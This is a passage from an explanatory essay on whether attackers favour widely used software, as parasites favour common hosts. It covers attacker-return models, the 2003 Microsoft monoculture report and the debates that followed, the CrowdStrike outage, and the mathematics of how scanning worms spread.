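# Do attackers concentrate on the most common software, as parasites do on common hosts?

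## What it means for attack to depend on how common a system is

Most computers, phones and websites run software that many others also run. A platform is software of this kind, such as an operating system like Windows or Android, or a program for managing websites. Its share is the fraction of comparable machines that run it. In *Malware and Market Share*, Arce (2016) put Windows at about 91% of personal computers that year and Apple's Mac system at 7.5%.

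A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Malware is software written to harm or misuse the machine it runs on, and it often gets onto the machine through an exploit. Because copies of a program are usually identical, a vulnerability in one copy is usually present in all of them, and an exploit that works once can work on every machine with the same flaw. A population in which nearly all machines run the same software is called a monoculture, after the farming term for land under a single crop.

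Many people who work in computer security believe that attackers target the systems with the most users. Kaspersky's *Adoption Rate and Popularity*, a page on the antivirus company's website, describes a close correlation between the number of malicious programs for Windows, Linux and Mac OS and how widely each is used, but gives no figures. Biologists have a similar idea about parasites and their hosts, and it is much more exact, so it is a useful standard of comparison.

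### The Red Queen hypothesis

The biological idea began as an attempt to explain why asexual plants and animals are very rare in nature. As Lively (2024) explains in *Through the Looking Glass*, a sexual female in a stable population leaves on average one son and one daughter, and only the daughter can give birth. A mutant female who clones herself leaves two daughters and then four granddaughters, compared with the sexual female's one. If clones survive equally well and have as many offspring, they should replace the sexual females within tens of generations.

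John Jaenike, in a 1978 paper in *Evolutionary Theory*, and Hamilton (1980), in *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite*, proposed that sex persists because of parasites. Parasites live short lives and evolve faster than their hosts, so selection quickly favours those that can infect the most common host type. Hosts of that type then leave fewer offspring. Rare types, which few parasites can infect, spread until one of them becomes common, and after a lag the parasites adapt to it. Sex is an advantage because it keeps producing varied young, some of them of types the parasites have not yet adapted to. Hamilton's version requires the parasites' virulence to be specific to particular host genotypes, because a parasite that infected every type equally well would give rare hosts no advantage.

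Negative frequency-dependent selection is a process in which a type does worse as it becomes common and better as it becomes rare. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* contrasts it with an arms race, in which new favourable types sweep through the whole population one after another. Biologists use the name "Red Queen" for both, which is confusing here because much of computer security looks like the arms race. Attackers find a flaw, the vendor issues a patch, most users install it, and attackers find another flaw. Being rare protects nobody in that sequence, which would run much the same way if every platform had an equal share.

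### Four tests

The parasite account contains four separate claims, and carrying it over to software means testing each one:

1. Specificity: an attack works on one type and not on the others.
2. Extra risk: per-machine risk, the chance that attackers compromise any one machine in a given period, rises with the platform's share.
3. Adoption: attacks cost the common platform users, who leave it or never join.
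4. Reversal: some other platform becomes common, and attackers follow it there.

Specificity is the claim that biologists still argue over. *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* reports substantial support for the Red Queen hypothesis but also a standing objection, that the match between parasite type and host type may not hold when the environment changes. Specificity is easier to establish in software, because an exploit works only on machines that have the flaw it targets. The exceptions include attacks on each user's own weaknesses, such as a guessable password, which Arce distinguishes from attacks on a weakness that all users of a platform share. A guessed password opens an account as easily from a Mac as from a Windows machine, so password theft, however common, is not evidence of a Red Queen process among platforms.

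### Why raw attack counts prove little

A platform's popularity increases the risk to each machine only if the platform receives more than its share of successful attacks. Suppose a million machines suffer 10,000 compromises a year, and one platform has 90% of both the machines and the compromises. That is 9,000 compromises among 900,000 machines and 1,000 among the other 100,000, so the risk is 1% a year for both groups. The common platform has nine times the victims because it has nine times the machines, and a user who switched would be no safer. If the common platform received 99% of the compromises instead, its machines would run a risk of 1.1%, against 0.1% for the rest.

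That arithmetic holds for compromised machines. Kaspersky's correlation concerns malicious programs, and one program can attack any number of machines. A proportional count of programs is therefore compatible with equal risk and also with very unequal risk, depending on how far each program reaches. (It is a poor count in any case, since some malware rewrites its own code after each infection and may look like many programs.)

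### The attacker's return

For an attacker who wants money, the return on an exploit is

return = machines × chance of success × value per machine − cost of the exploit.

This formula slightly expands the model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the profit from each victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The argument about popularity depends mostly on that cost. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, as the paper points out, but not a thousand times less. The formula does not cover people who attack out of curiosity, for a cause or for a government. For example, a spy who wants one ministry's files has to attack whatever software the ministry runs, however rare it is.

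There is evidence that developing a new exploit takes a lot of effort. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, uses attack records from more than a million machines running Symantec security products. If new exploits took almost no effort, attackers would keep moving to new flaws. In the records, it took more than two years before a machine that had already been attacked was more likely to face an attack on a different flaw than another attack on the same one.

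A hypothetical example shows the effect of a fixed cost. Platform A has 900,000 machines and platform B has 100,000. An exploit succeeds against 1% of the machines on each platform, and each compromised machine is worth $1.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Return if the exploit costs $2,000 | $7,000 | −$1,000 |
| Return if the exploit costs $500 | $8,500 | $500 |
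| Attackers who can break even at $500 each | 18 | 2 |

When an exploit costs $2,000, only A is worth attacking, and B's users are safe only because there are few of them. At $500, both are worth attacking. The last row shows what happens if attackers keep entering until profit falls to zero, with each buying an exploit and those on the same platform sharing its takings. Eighteen attack A and two attack B, the same ratio as the machines. But each attacker can try an exploit on every machine on the platform, so a machine on A faces eighteen attackers and a machine on B faces two.

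Nine times as many attackers need not mean nine times the risk, because their exploits may all work on the same machines. If every exploit compromises the same 1% of machines (those whose owners never install patches, say), A's eighteen attackers share one set of victims, and the risk per machine is 1% on both platforms. If each exploit instead compromised a fresh 1% at random, eighteen attempts would compromise about 16.5% of A and two would compromise about 2% of B, and the larger takings from A would attract still more attackers. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between. In the model that Allodi and colleagues propose, an attacker has little reason to build a second exploit for a software version that the first already reaches, which suggests a good deal of overlap. If an exploit costs $2,000, overlap doesn't affect the comparison, because only A's machines are at risk. The prediction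 that the common platform faces extra risk is therefore firmest where an exploit costs more than attackers could earn from the rare one.

This depends on exploits being reusable. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attacks that can each reach only one machine, 9,000 of them on A and 1,000 on B. They then hit one machine in a hundred on either platform, so dividing attacks in proportion to each platform's share leaves the risk per machine equal. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes a similar distinction between scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of users attacked, and targeted attacks, which take effort for each user. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to find victims of above-average value to compensate.

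The invented case also gives both platforms the same security, which favors B. Carlini and colleagues describe the most widely used systems as the best protected and the hardest to attack. Attackers may still prefer them. Arce repeats an example from Adam O'Donnell in which Windows has 85% of machines, the Mac has 4%, and the Mac stops 80% of attacks. Attackers who count expected victims will target only Windows unless it stops more than about 99% of attacks. If Windows stopped 98%, an attempt on a Windows machine would succeed one time in fifty, compared with one in five on a Mac, but Windows would still be the better target.

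*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) works out where the switch comes, for an attacker who wants to do harm and can strike either a system shared by K users or a single outlying target. Harm from the shared system is M for each user, so it grows with K; harm from the outlier is a fixed amount v. Write D for the additional cost of the shared system, in effort and in expected punishment, and λ for the value that the attacker puts on a unit of harm. The two options are equal when

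K* = v/M + D/(λM).

The attacker prefers the outlier below K* and the shared system above it. Better protection or a higher chance of punishment raises D, and therefore how large a system can grow before it becomes the preferred target. The threshold can also fall. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025 that language models would make exploits cheap enough for attackers to target programs with only thousands of users, which corresponds to the drop from $2,000 to $500 in the invented case.

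### When users respond

Some economic models also let users respond to attackers. In *The Impact of Malicious Agents on the Enterprise Software Industry*, Galbreth and Shor model two firms selling competing products, where a customer's chance of suffering a successful attack is proportional to the product's share. Without attackers, a sufficiently better product takes the whole market. With them, some customers choose the worse product because few others use it. The technology chief of one national firm told one of the authors that it had dropped a popular package for this reason, because whatever support and information the firm got with it, "an army of hackers and script-kiddies gets, too". Galbreth and Shor assume the link between share and risk, so their result shows how customers would respond to the extra risk but doesn't establish that it exists.

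In Arce's model, users choose a platform and attackers choose a target. Attackers are indifferent between two platforms when the square of market share times the chance that an attack succeeds is the same for both. Share is squared because it counts both as the reward and as the proportion of users to be found on the platform. A platform with 90% of the market would therefore have to be 81 times harder to breach than a rival with 10%, and platforms with equal security would split the market evenly. On the 2016 figures, Windows would have needed to be roughly 147 times harder to breach than the Mac, which is hard to believe. More likely, share depends mostly on things other than security.

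Neither Galbreth and Shor's model nor Arce's produces the whole Red Queen cycle. In Galbreth and Shor's, firms, customers and attackers each move once, and in Arce's, users and attackers settle into a balance. For the cycle to reverse, attackers must arrive late enough that a newly common platform is somewhat safe at first.

### Choice, spread and correlated loss

Attackers choose which platform to attack partly by how common it is, because that affects their return. Warnings about monoculture often don't distinguish this from two other effects of everybody having the same software.

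One of these is the spread of worms, which are malware that passes from machine to machine by itself. Suppose each infected machine tries to infect five others at random before its owner cleans it. If 90% of machines have the vulnerable software, it infects 4.5 of them on average in the early stages, and the outbreak grows. If 10% have it, it infects 0.5 on average, and the outbreak dies out. The risk to each machine therefore rises with the software's share even if the worm's author chose the platform at random, so finding that common software carries extra risk does not by itself show that attackers prefer common targets.

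Correlated loss means many machines failing together because they share a flaw. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) describes monoculture as a situation in which a single vulnerability can compromise all the computers that run the same software. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) observes that, for a given target, attacks by worms and by botnets (networks of hijacked machines) typically all fail or all succeed. If a million machines each have a 1% risk of failing per year, and the risks are independent, about 10,000 fail every year. If they all depend on one flaw, each year there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that they all fail at once. An insurer or a government has good reason to fear the second case far more. A single user's risk is 1% in both cases, and moving to a rare platform with the same 1% risk would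 not lower it.

Correlated loss can therefore be severe even in a population where common types suffer no disadvantage, and a faulty update can cause it without any attacker. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013), which sides with Dan Geer and colleagues' 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance, compares the hundreds of millions of identical software copies on the internet to mass farming. It calls them an attractive target, which is a claim about what attackers choose. It also warns that one exploit could compromise tens of millions of machines, but this is a claim about correlated loss, and evidence for it does not show that attackers prefer common software.

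### Rival explanations

Even if a common platform has a higher per-machine risk, its share may not be the cause, because the other terms of the attacker's return can also differ between platforms.

A heavily attacked platform may simply have weaker security. Galbreth and Shor recount an older argument that software vendors compete for dominance first and attend to security once they have it, which would make a platform both common and insecure. The opposite error is also possible. Arce suggests that users of minority platforms may believe their systems are more secure because few attackers have tried to break them.

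A system may attract attacks because its victims are richer. If each machine on B were worth $10 instead of $1, attacking B would yield $10,000, and attackers would prefer it to A even though A is nine times the size. A platform that banks and large firms favour could be heavily attacked for that reason alone. If it were also the most common platform, it would be hard to separate the effect of its users' wealth from the effect of how common it is.

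Attacks are more likely to succeed when users are careless. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, the pool of exploitable machines shrinks as owners install patches and antivirus updates, so a platform whose users are slow to install them stays profitable to attack for longer. The most common platform may well have more than its share of such users, if beginners tend to buy what everyone else has.

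Biased detection is the most awkward rival explanation because it affects the evidence, not the risk. Galbreth and Shor quote a study that found few vulnerabilities in the rarer web browsers and attributed this to how little effort had gone into looking for them. Records of attacks have a similar problem. The Symantec data cover only people who used the company's products and agreed to share their records. To measure the risk per machine, researchers must count the machines that escaped attack as well as those that did not. They have come closest to this with websites, whose software an outsider can often identify.

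## The 2003 report on the security cost of Microsoft's monopoly

On 24 September 2003, seven computer security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the best-known case against software monoculture. They argued that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers endangered national security and that governments should act to end it. The lead author, Dan Geer, was chief technology officer of the security firm @stake. His co-authors included Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security for a general audience, and the consultant Perry Metzger. Their argument is mostly about what happens once an attack succeeds, with little about which platform attackers choose.

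The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had an interest in the matter. *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003) reported on the day of publication that the association's members included Microsoft's rivals Oracle, Sun and America Online, and that it had taken part in the antitrust cases against Microsoft. The association wrote an introduction accusing Microsoft of illegally shutting out competitors. The authors said that the association's position had not influenced them. Geer lost his job the next day, according to *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003). His employer, @stake, which did business with Microsoft, said that it had not approved the report and did not share its opinions. eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* noted that both companies denied Microsoft had any part in the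 dismissal.

### The argument

The report starts from Microsoft's market share. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, by one estimate, and more than 97% worldwide, by another. Nearly all desktop computers therefore had the same vulnerabilities.

Geer and colleagues then identify two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, which a government can protect if it will pay for guards and backups. The other is a cascade, an attack that spreads from machine to machine on its own. The authors think the worms Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the software on the next machine was so predictable. Backups don't protect against a cascade, because a backup with the same flaw fails along with the original. The only protection is to run different kinds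 of software, for the same reason that farmers plant more than one crop.

Users could not easily bring this about by leaving. Microsoft tied its applications to its operating system through complicated and undocumented connections, and anyone who exchanged files with Office users more or less had to use Office too. The authors call this lock-in. Lock-in matters for the comparison with parasites because, if it is strong, attacks drive few users away from the common platform and the adoption test fails.

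The next step concerns the quality of the software. The authors take over a rule of thumb that a program's complexity grows with the square of its length, and assume that flaws grow with complexity:

flaws ∝ (lines of code)².

They put Microsoft's operating systems at 4 to 6 times the length of competing ones. Squaring gives 16 to 36, which they report as 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Nobody had counted the flaws, and the authors call the figure a default assumption. It also depends on how a program is built. If a program consists of separate parts that barely affect one another, adding more parts of the same size increases the flaws only in proportion, and 4 to 6 times the code brings 4 to 6 times the flaws. The authors reply that Microsoft's tight integration merged the parts into one. (Their arithmetic slips in another place. They say that the code of Internet Explorer grew by 220% a year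 and its complexity by 380%, but 380% is the result for code that grows to 2.2 times its size, which is a rise of 120%.)

According to the report, patches did not solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Repairs to such a complex system often introduce new flaws. Many ordinary users never installed the patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to.

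The report argued against splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would replace one monopoly with two. It called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces and to offer Office on Linux and the Mac. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or a government.

### Where attackers' choices come in

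The argument about cascades concerns correlated loss and the spread of worms. The argument about complexity is one of the rival explanations for a high rate of attack, because a system with 15 times as many flaws would be a bad choice even if only 5% of people used it. At the launch, two of the report's authors played down the complexity argument. Metzger told reporters that the problem would be the same if every machine ran Apple's Mac OS X, and Schneier said he did not blame Microsoft, as Ward reported. But it matters whether poor quality or uniformity is causing the damage, because better code would fix only the former.

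The report offers little on attackers' preferences beyond a remark that a monoculture is a convenient reservoir of machines from which to launch attacks. Geer went further in *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Dave Aucsmith, writing that Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktops drew a near-monopoly of attacks. Like the raw counts in the previous section, that claim is compatible with equal risk, but it is also compatible with a much higher risk for Windows users. If Windows has 97% of machines, its users run the same risk as everybody else when they suffer 97% of compromises, and about thirty times the risk when they suffer 99.9%.

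Geer made his fullest statement about attackers the following year, in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004). He argued that in a monoculture an attacker needs to know only one target well, and that a more varied population would demand more skill and so reduce the number of attackers. This is the fixed-cost argument applied to learning a platform instead of obtaining an exploit. He also quoted the Red Queen's line about running to stay in the same place, but he was describing the arms race to keep computers secure, not an advantage for rare types.

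The clearest account of extra risk in this period is a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004). Felten called the additional risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty" and traced it to two causes: attackers prefer common products, and infections spread faster among them. The penalty is a reason to choose something rarer, although people may care more about compatibility. Each new user also raises the penalty for all the others. Suppose the expected loss is one cent per user for every thousand people on the platform. Someone who joins a platform of a million takes on an expected loss of $10 and adds a thousandth of a cent to the loss of each existing user, which comes to another $10. The newcomer has no reason to consider the second $10, so too many people will choose the popular product even if they all understand the risk. Felten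 did not try to measure the penalty.

### The case for uniformity

The critics began by denying that diversity would make anyone safer. Michael Gartenberg, a Jupiter Research analyst whom Olavsrud quoted at length, argued that any popular operating system attracts virus writers, who would turn to the alternatives if those became popular. He recalled that Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's share was in double figures. "Monoculture has nothing to do with it," he concluded. But his argument is closer to the Red Queen than anything in the 2003 report, because he claimed both that popular systems are at greater risk and that attackers would switch targets if other systems became popular. If he is right, people who move to a rare system are safer until enough others join them. Geer agreed in part, telling the same publication that an all-Linux monoculture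 would be just as bad.

Gartenberg pointed out that the Computer Emergency Response Team, which tracks security flaws, issued 29 advisories in 2002, and that 16 of them involved Linux or other open-source products. This was thin evidence about risk, because the number of advisories reflects how many flaws were announced, not how many machines were compromised.

His argument about firms was stronger. Computers in a firm are connected, so one weak system can expose the rest, and a firm with two operating systems has to secure both. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) made the same point about staff, who would have to watch for flaws in Linux as well as in Windows. RedMonk conceded that a mix of desktop systems might be less exposed to a single catastrophic failure, but hoped that such failures would be very rare. Aucsmith, in his reply to Geer, compared computers to aircraft. An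 airline could buy many types of plane so that one design fault never grounded the whole fleet, but airlines standardise because mixed fleets cost more to buy, run and maintain.

Uniformity may also improve defence directly. Geer acknowledged this in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (December 2005), where he described two coherent policies. One is to embrace monoculture, because identical machines allow consistent management of risk, and the other is to avoid it for the sake of survival. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis developed the first policy further in *Application Communities*. They proposed that many copies of the same program watch for flaws and attacks together, so that a copy which detects one can warn all the others. The warning is most useful to machines with the same flaw. Because the first detected attack would help protect every other copy, the risk per machine could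 fall as the platform grows.

### The debate of June 2004

Geer defended his position on 30 June 2004 in Boston, at the annual technical conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. His opponent was Scott Charney, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime who had become Microsoft's chief security strategist.

Charney argued that Windows machines already differed more than people supposed, and that splitting computers evenly between two systems would achieve little. Attackers could write one program that worked on both, or release two at once. They might not even need to target both. Slammer affected less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet, according to Felten's account of the evening, CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, but still caused great disruption by flooding the network with traffic. If so few machines can do so much damage, Charney said, the world would need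 millions of operating systems, and he did not see how that could work. One attendee's notes, *USENIX '04* (cdevers, 2004), record a further argument that ending the monoculture would not stop spies who want to read or alter data, because they do not depend on it.

The benefit of a second platform depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each platform has a 10% chance per year of an attack that disables all its machines, and attacks on different platforms are independent.

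| Chance in one year | One platform | Two equal platforms |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of all machines fail | 10% | 19% |
| All machines fail | 10% | 1% |
| A given machine fails | 10% | 10% |

Adding a platform makes total failure much rarer and partial failure nearly twice as common. That helps against an attack that wipes disks but hurts against one that floods the network, which needs only half the machines or far fewer. A reader of Felten's account made this objection using three platforms, and Felten accepted that modest diversity might leave the internet more exposed to flooding and a bit less exposed to attacks that destroy data. The last row does not change because adding a platform changes only how correlated the losses are. Charney's program that attacks both systems breaks the assumption of independence and would push the 1% back up towards 10%.

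Metzger asked from the floor whether Charney would really claim that having only Windows machines made anyone safer from worms. Charney answered that the problem was old, unpatched copies of Windows, and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most. A questioner from Google said that even though his company ran several platforms, an attack from Windows machines elsewhere could still swamp its Unix servers and use up its bandwidth.

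Avi Rubin, the moderator, polled the audience before and after the debate. A large majority sided with Geer beforehand, and a smaller but still clear majority did afterward. Felten voted for both men, since Geer argued that monoculture is dangerous and Charney argued that the proposed remedy would do little. In a comment on Felten's account, Geer wrote that Charney had in effect conceded the danger in order to argue about the remedy.

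### The 43% threshold

During the questions, Geer said the danger of system-wide failure rises sharply once one system has more than 50%, or possibly 43%, of the total. The lower figure comes from a simulation by Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*. They built an artificial network of 12,000 nodes in which a few nodes have many links and most have few, as on the internet. They made 1% of the nodes, chosen at random, susceptible to an attack, let the attack spread among them, and counted how many nodes in the network lost all their connections. They repeated this with 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. The number of disconnected nodes rose steadily until 43% of the network was susceptible, and then jumped. When they made the best-connected nodes susceptible first, the jump came at about 17%.

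Gorman and colleagues warned against treating these as hard numbers for making decisions, because the results could vary widely with the shape of the network and the type of attack. The simulation also assumes an attack takes place, so it contains no evidence about which software attackers prefer.

The simulation also doesn't describe desktop computers very well. The damage it simulates is a loss of connection, which is serious when a router fails because routers pass on other people's traffic, but desktop computers don't do this. Netcraft's *Microsoft Not a Threat to US National Security* describes a later study in which a George Mason University team that included Gorman drew this conclusion. Microsoft had 97% of desktops but only 21% of web servers, and the core of the network would keep running however many Windows machines failed, "even if there is nobody left to send traffic". Cisco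 had 85% of the market for routers, which are at the core, although the team thought routers were less exposed to attacks that spread by themselves.

Geer nevertheless applied the threshold to laptops. He wrote in 2005 that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35% ran Linux, so there was almost no chance of a cascade among them. He said this matched Gorman's 43% exactly. The conclusion may be correct, but supporting it requires a model of how infections pass between laptops, and Gorman's model describes how a network falls apart.

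The 2003 report gives no derivation for its 50% limit either. If two systems each had half the market, both would be over Gorman's threshold, and the simple worm from the previous section, in which each infected machine tries five others, would still spread. At a 50% share, each infected machine infects 2.5 more, and the outbreak dies out only if the share is below 20%. The limit does guarantee that an attack on one system leaves half the machines working.

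### Geer's estimates

Geer's 2005 article also tried to work out how many desktop computers attackers controlled. Symantec had estimated that 30,000 machines a day were joining botnets. Geer assumed that a machine stayed infected for 100 days before its owner repaired it, and that the world had 200 million PCs. The share infected at any one time is then

new infections per day × days infected ÷ total machines.

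He put the answer at about 15% and remarked that it felt high. It was ten times too high, since 30,000 × 100 is 3 million, which is 1.5% of 200 million. The extra factor of ten probably came from the printed equation, which appears to use 30 × 10⁴, or 300,000, infections a day. Even the corrected figure doesn't show the effect of popularity, because Geer would have needed to do the same calculation for Macs or Linux machines.

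His second calculation is sound on its own terms. It concerns a firm in which one infected machine is enough to infect all the others. If each of y machines has an independent chance x of catching an infection from outside, the chance that none does is (1 − x)^y, so the chance that the firm falls is

1 − (1 − x)^y.

The firm has an even chance of escaping infection when each machine's chance of being infected is x = 1 − 0.5^(1/y), where y is the number of machines. That is about 1 in 7,200 for 5,000 machines and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000. Geer counted 25 million websites. If only about 3,500 of them were infected and each of 5,000 employees visited one site at random, the firm would have a worse than even chance of escaping.

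The formula has no term for platform share, but splitting the firm's machines between two systems shows its effect. Suppose 2,500 machines run Windows and 2,500 run Linux, the individual risk is still 1 in 7,200, and infections cannot cross from one system to the other. Each half now has a 29% chance of being compromised, so the risk to any given machine drops from 50% to 29%. The chance that at least one half is compromised is still 50%, but the chance that both are is only about 9%. In this example, a machine is less safe in a larger group of identical machines, even though no attacker chose the group for its size.

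The formula depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that infections cannot cross the split. If they can, through a stolen password for example, the split gains nothing. The second is that outside infections are independent, but in a monoculture they tend to arrive together. In the extreme case, where a flaw exposes either every employee or none, the firm's chance of infection is no more than the individual risk, 1 in 7,200. The formula therefore overstates how often a uniform firm is infected, by an amount that depends on how correlated infections are across its machines.

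### Second thoughts

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and asked for advice. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not the Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report) of Cornell University assembled a workshop of experts. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), recommends going ahead with the plan.

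Its reasoning depends on a distinction between three kinds of attack:

- Configuration attacks use mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everybody.
- Technology attacks use flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, since every machine has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use the confidence that its neighbours place in it. Diversity makes these worse, because an attacker can look for a way in through any of several systems.

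The participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common because they were the easiest, though they had no data on this. They expected attackers to turn to flaws in the common software once the Air Force had closed off the easy route, so the Air Force would need a defence ready. They favoured artificial diversity, which makes copies of the same program differ internally. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, also called a monoculture with automated diversity a very sensible defence. Microsoft had already begun to build something like this into Windows Vista, which Geer had taken as "total vindication", according to Naraine (2006), in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

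Bruce Schneier partly changed his mind. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still held that a monoculture is dangerous, but found three faults in the analysis he had signed. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their patches, firewalls, antivirus software and networks, which is why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff have set up. Third, two or three systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow.

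The security specialist Marcus Ranum had made the first point in 2003, and Geer answered it in the 2004 debate. Geer said a monoculture does not require identical machines, only enough machines with a vulnerability in common. The Storm figures fit either view, because an infection rate of 1% or less shows that machines with the same operating system are far from sharing every weakness, but Charney's own example of Slammer shows that such a rate can be enough to do serious harm. Schneier's second point holds, at least for firms with limited staff. The third depends partly on what one wants to prevent, since running two systems helps a lot against total failure but little against flooding. Schneier added that a mixed network is only as secure as its weakest part, which is true of a firm whose machines trust one another but much less true of millions of unrelated households.

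The 2003 report's argument about quality was also out of date. In response to Schneier's essay, the security research firm Securosis observed that much of the original case had rested on Microsoft's poor attitude to security, and that the company had since greatly improved its products. The argument about shared flaws did not depend on that attitude.

### The CrowdStrike outage and dependence on one vendor

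On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, card payments and emergency telephone lines. Cloud Wars cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses and quotes the 2003 report on the need to diversify risk.

A bug in the update, not an attack, caused the outage. As The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* explains, the bug combined badly with the privileges that Windows gives to security tools, and machines tried to restart and failed. This is a nearly pure case of correlated loss. Prospect's *When Monoculture Leads to Monofailure* blames monoculture for the outage and adds that Windows, with roughly 73% of desktops, is a popular target because it is common. The outage supports the first claim but isn't evidence for or against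 the second, since no attacker chose a target.

The CrowdStrike outage bears on the argument for uniform defence. The software that failed was meant to protect the machines, and the automatic system that would have sent them all a good update at once sent them a bad one. CrowdStrike's share was far smaller than Microsoft's, so a limit on operating systems alone would not have addressed the faulty component. Such a limit would still have reduced the damage at a firm that ran half its machines on something other than Windows, because the bug only did harm on Windows.

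The outage revived the antitrust argument. *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and Digital Monoculture* (2024), by the digital rights group EFF, called on regulators to break up what it called digital monocultures. The year before, EFF had urged the Federal Trade Commission to make it easier for customers to switch between cloud services and to combine them. Microsoft had advised the commission not to intervene, arguing that centralised services are good for security. Geer and Aucsmith had had much the same disagreement about the desktop twenty years earlier.

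Critics have since concentrated on the US government, whose purchasing rules could enforce something like the 50% limit without new antitrust law. In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) argued that most organisations can manage the risk of a monoculture but that in government systems it threatens national security. A later opinion piece in CyberScoop blames Microsoft's licensing terms for making it hard for agencies to leave. This applies the 2003 report's lock-in argument to Microsoft's largest customer.

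The most recent version of the argument is a Daily Wire opinion piece, *America Needs To Renegotiate Its Most Famous Software Marriage*, which responds to Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. It assumes that attackers will find the flaws in government systems, and asks how far the damage will spread when agencies all depend on one supplier. This is again an argument about correlated loss. If models do make exploits much cheaper, as Carlini and colleagues predicted, attackers will have less reason to pass over rare software, so agencies that switch to it will gain less protection from its rarity. Spreading agencies over several suppliers would still make it less likely that one flaw compromises them all.

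## Computer worms and the number of vulnerable machines

Four large worms spread across the internet between 2001 and 2004, and researchers measured them closely enough to test how much the number of vulnerable machines mattered. Much of the evidence comes from the University of California, San Diego, where researchers monitored a block of internet addresses that almost no machines used. The block held about 1/256 of all addresses, so a worm that chose addresses at random sent about one in every 256 packets there.

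### How a scanning worm spreads

Three of the worms, Code Red, Slammer and Witty, found their victims by guessing. An infected machine picked an address at random, tried the exploit there and went on to another address. Each attempt is a scan. Internet addresses were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion, and most scans reached nothing that the worm could infect. If N machines are vulnerable, a scan finds one of them with probability N/2^32. An infected machine that makes s scans a second therefore infects others at the rate

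growth rate = s × N ÷ 2^32.

Every new victim begins scanning too, so the outbreak grows exponentially at first and doubles every 0.69 ÷ (growth rate) seconds. It slows down as more of the scans reach machines that already have the worm. Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, give the full equation for I infected machines:

new infections per second = s × I × (N − I) ÷ 2^32.

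The number of infected machines follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and levelling off when few targets remain. The table applies the equation to a worm that starts on one machine and makes 1,000 scans a second.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| 100,000 | 30 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 5 minutes | 66 minutes |
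| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 8 hours |

Common software would therefore suffer faster outbreaks even if worm writers picked their targets at random. They may also prefer common programs. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) expected them to look hardest at widely used software, because a worm that attacked it would spread faster and capture more machines.

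These two effects are hard to separate afterwards. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) reports that a worm called Ramen attacked Red Hat Linux in January 2001 but spread only to a limited extent. Most new worms die out without infecting many computers, according to *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002). Most famous outbreaks would therefore involve common software even if worm writers attacked every kind of software equally often.

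N also differs from a platform's share because it counts only the machines that have the flaw and that the worm can reach. A survey cited in the 2002 paper by Zou and colleagues found about 6 million web servers running Microsoft's IIS in June 2001. Code Red, which attacked IIS the next month, infected about 6% of that number.

### The threshold for an outbreak

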